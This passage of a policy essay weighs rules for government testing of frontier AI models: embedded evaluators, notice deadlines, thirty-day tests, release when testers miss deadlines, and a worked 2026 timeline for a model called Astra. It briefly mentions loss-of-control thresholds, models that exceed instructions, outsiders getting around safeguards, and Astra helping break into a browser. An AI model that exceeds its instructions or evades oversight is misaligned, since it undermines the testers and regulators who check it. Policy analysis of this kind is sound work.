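
An evaluator who sees unfinished tests could notify the government without waiting for the chief executive. Suppose the company fails to declare 30 percent of threshold crossings and the evaluator misses 40 percent. If these failures were independent, 12 percent of crossings (0.3 × 0.4) would go unreported. But the company and the evaluator would often rely on the same tests, so the true figure would be between 12 and 30 percent.

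The evaluators also need the access they were promised. According to thezvi, the laboratories have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. A law could make evaluators liable for leaking secrets and let them tell the regulator when a company refuses them access. It would also have to stop the company from replacing an evaluator who gave unwelcome notice.

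Regular government testing would remove much of the reward for staying silent. But a test every six months would miss many releases. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks. Governments could instead run a short check on every new frontier model and a longer test on those that looked dangerous.

Testing every model need not overwhelm the testers. Suppose five companies each release six models a year. If all 30 models had a thirty-day test, about 2.5 tests would be running at once on average. If every model had a seven-day check and ten also had the thirty-day test, the average would be about 1.4. The testing body would still need enough staff to handle several releases in the same week.

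### What happens when the tester is late

The American AI Security Act would allow a model's release if the government missed its deadline. De Mooy also favours release by default. She thinks officials who want to keep restricting the model after the deadline should have to name a separate legal power and explain why it applies.

Allowing a model's release when government testing ends without a result protects companies from an agency that delays a model for political reasons or because it has too few staff. But a government could then weaken the law by cutting the agency's budget, because more tests would end without a result. Blocking release in such cases would protect the public from untested models, but an understaffed agency could keep harmless ones off the market for months.

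A reasonable compromise is to allow one extension, require written reasons, and publish every missed deadline. The thirty days should start only when testers have working access to the model, because otherwise the company could use them up by sending it late.

### An example of a mixed rule

These parts could fit together as follows:

1. **Coverage.** The rule applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The regulator can add a company whose models are comparably capable.
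2. **Thresholds.** The regulator publishes minimum thresholds for cyberattack, weapons, automated research and loss of control. A company's filed threshold applies if it is stricter, and the company needs approval to loosen it.
3. **Notice.** A company must notify the regulator within two days of concluding that it cannot rule out a crossing. Embedded evaluators can also give notice. Hiding a crossing can cost up to 3 percent of annual turnover.
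4. **Testing.** The government tests the model for up to thirty days, with one possible extension of thirty more. It also gets seven days with the final version, which may overlap with the main test. Testers can look for any severe danger, including a tendency to exceed instructions.
5. **Release.** No outside customer or partner may use the model during the tests. If the government misses the deadline, the company can release the model unless officials use a separate blocking power.
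6. **Other models.** Every other new frontier model from a covered company gets a seven-day check before release. If testers cannot rule out a crossing, the full test follows.
7. **Incidents.** A serious incident in training, testing or internal use also starts a test, as does credible evidence that outsiders can get around a released model's safeguards.

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Suppose it had notified the regulator the next day and given testers access immediately, and that the final version was ready on 1 September:

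| Date in 2026 | Event under the example rule |
|---|---|
| **7 August** | OpenAI gives notice, and the thirty-day test begins |
| **1 September** | The seven-day check of the final version begins |
| **3 September** | OpenAI's actual release date |
| **6 September** | The main test ends |
| **8 September** | The final check ends, and OpenAI can release Astra |
| **6 October** | The latest end of the main test if the government extends it |

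Without an extension, Astra would have been five days late, which would have cost OpenAI $25 million at $5 million a day. The extension would have increased the delay to 33 days and the cost to $165 million.

Suppose OpenAI had given no early notice and had submitted Astra as an ordinary model on 27 August. The seven-day check would have ended on 3 September. OpenAI's experts needed 41 hours of Astra's work to break into the browser, so capable testers might well have found enough in a week to require the full test. That test would have ended on 3 October, 30 days after the actual release. Early notice would have saved OpenAI 25 days if the check was good enough to find the danger.

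### What the example rule would still miss

The rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the incident clause takes effect only after something has gone wrong.

Testers could also make the same mistake as the company, such as failing to draw out everything the model can do. Testing a model for thirty days would reveal little about automated research. Embedded evaluators could examine the company's records of its progress, but they would still have to decide how much of that progress came from AI.

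Coverage would also remain incomplete. A small developer might build a dangerous model with less computing power before the regulator noticed. A foreign company could publish a model's weights without submitting it to American testers, and nobody could recall the copies.

The trigger rule determines when the government must test a model, but not how much risk should stop a release. If testers found that a model made a biological attack slightly more likely, Anthropic's October draft would probably let the company release it because the danger was not imminent. Amodei's outline might let the authorities block the same model as an unacceptable risk. Congress would have to choose between those standards, whoever set the testing threshold.
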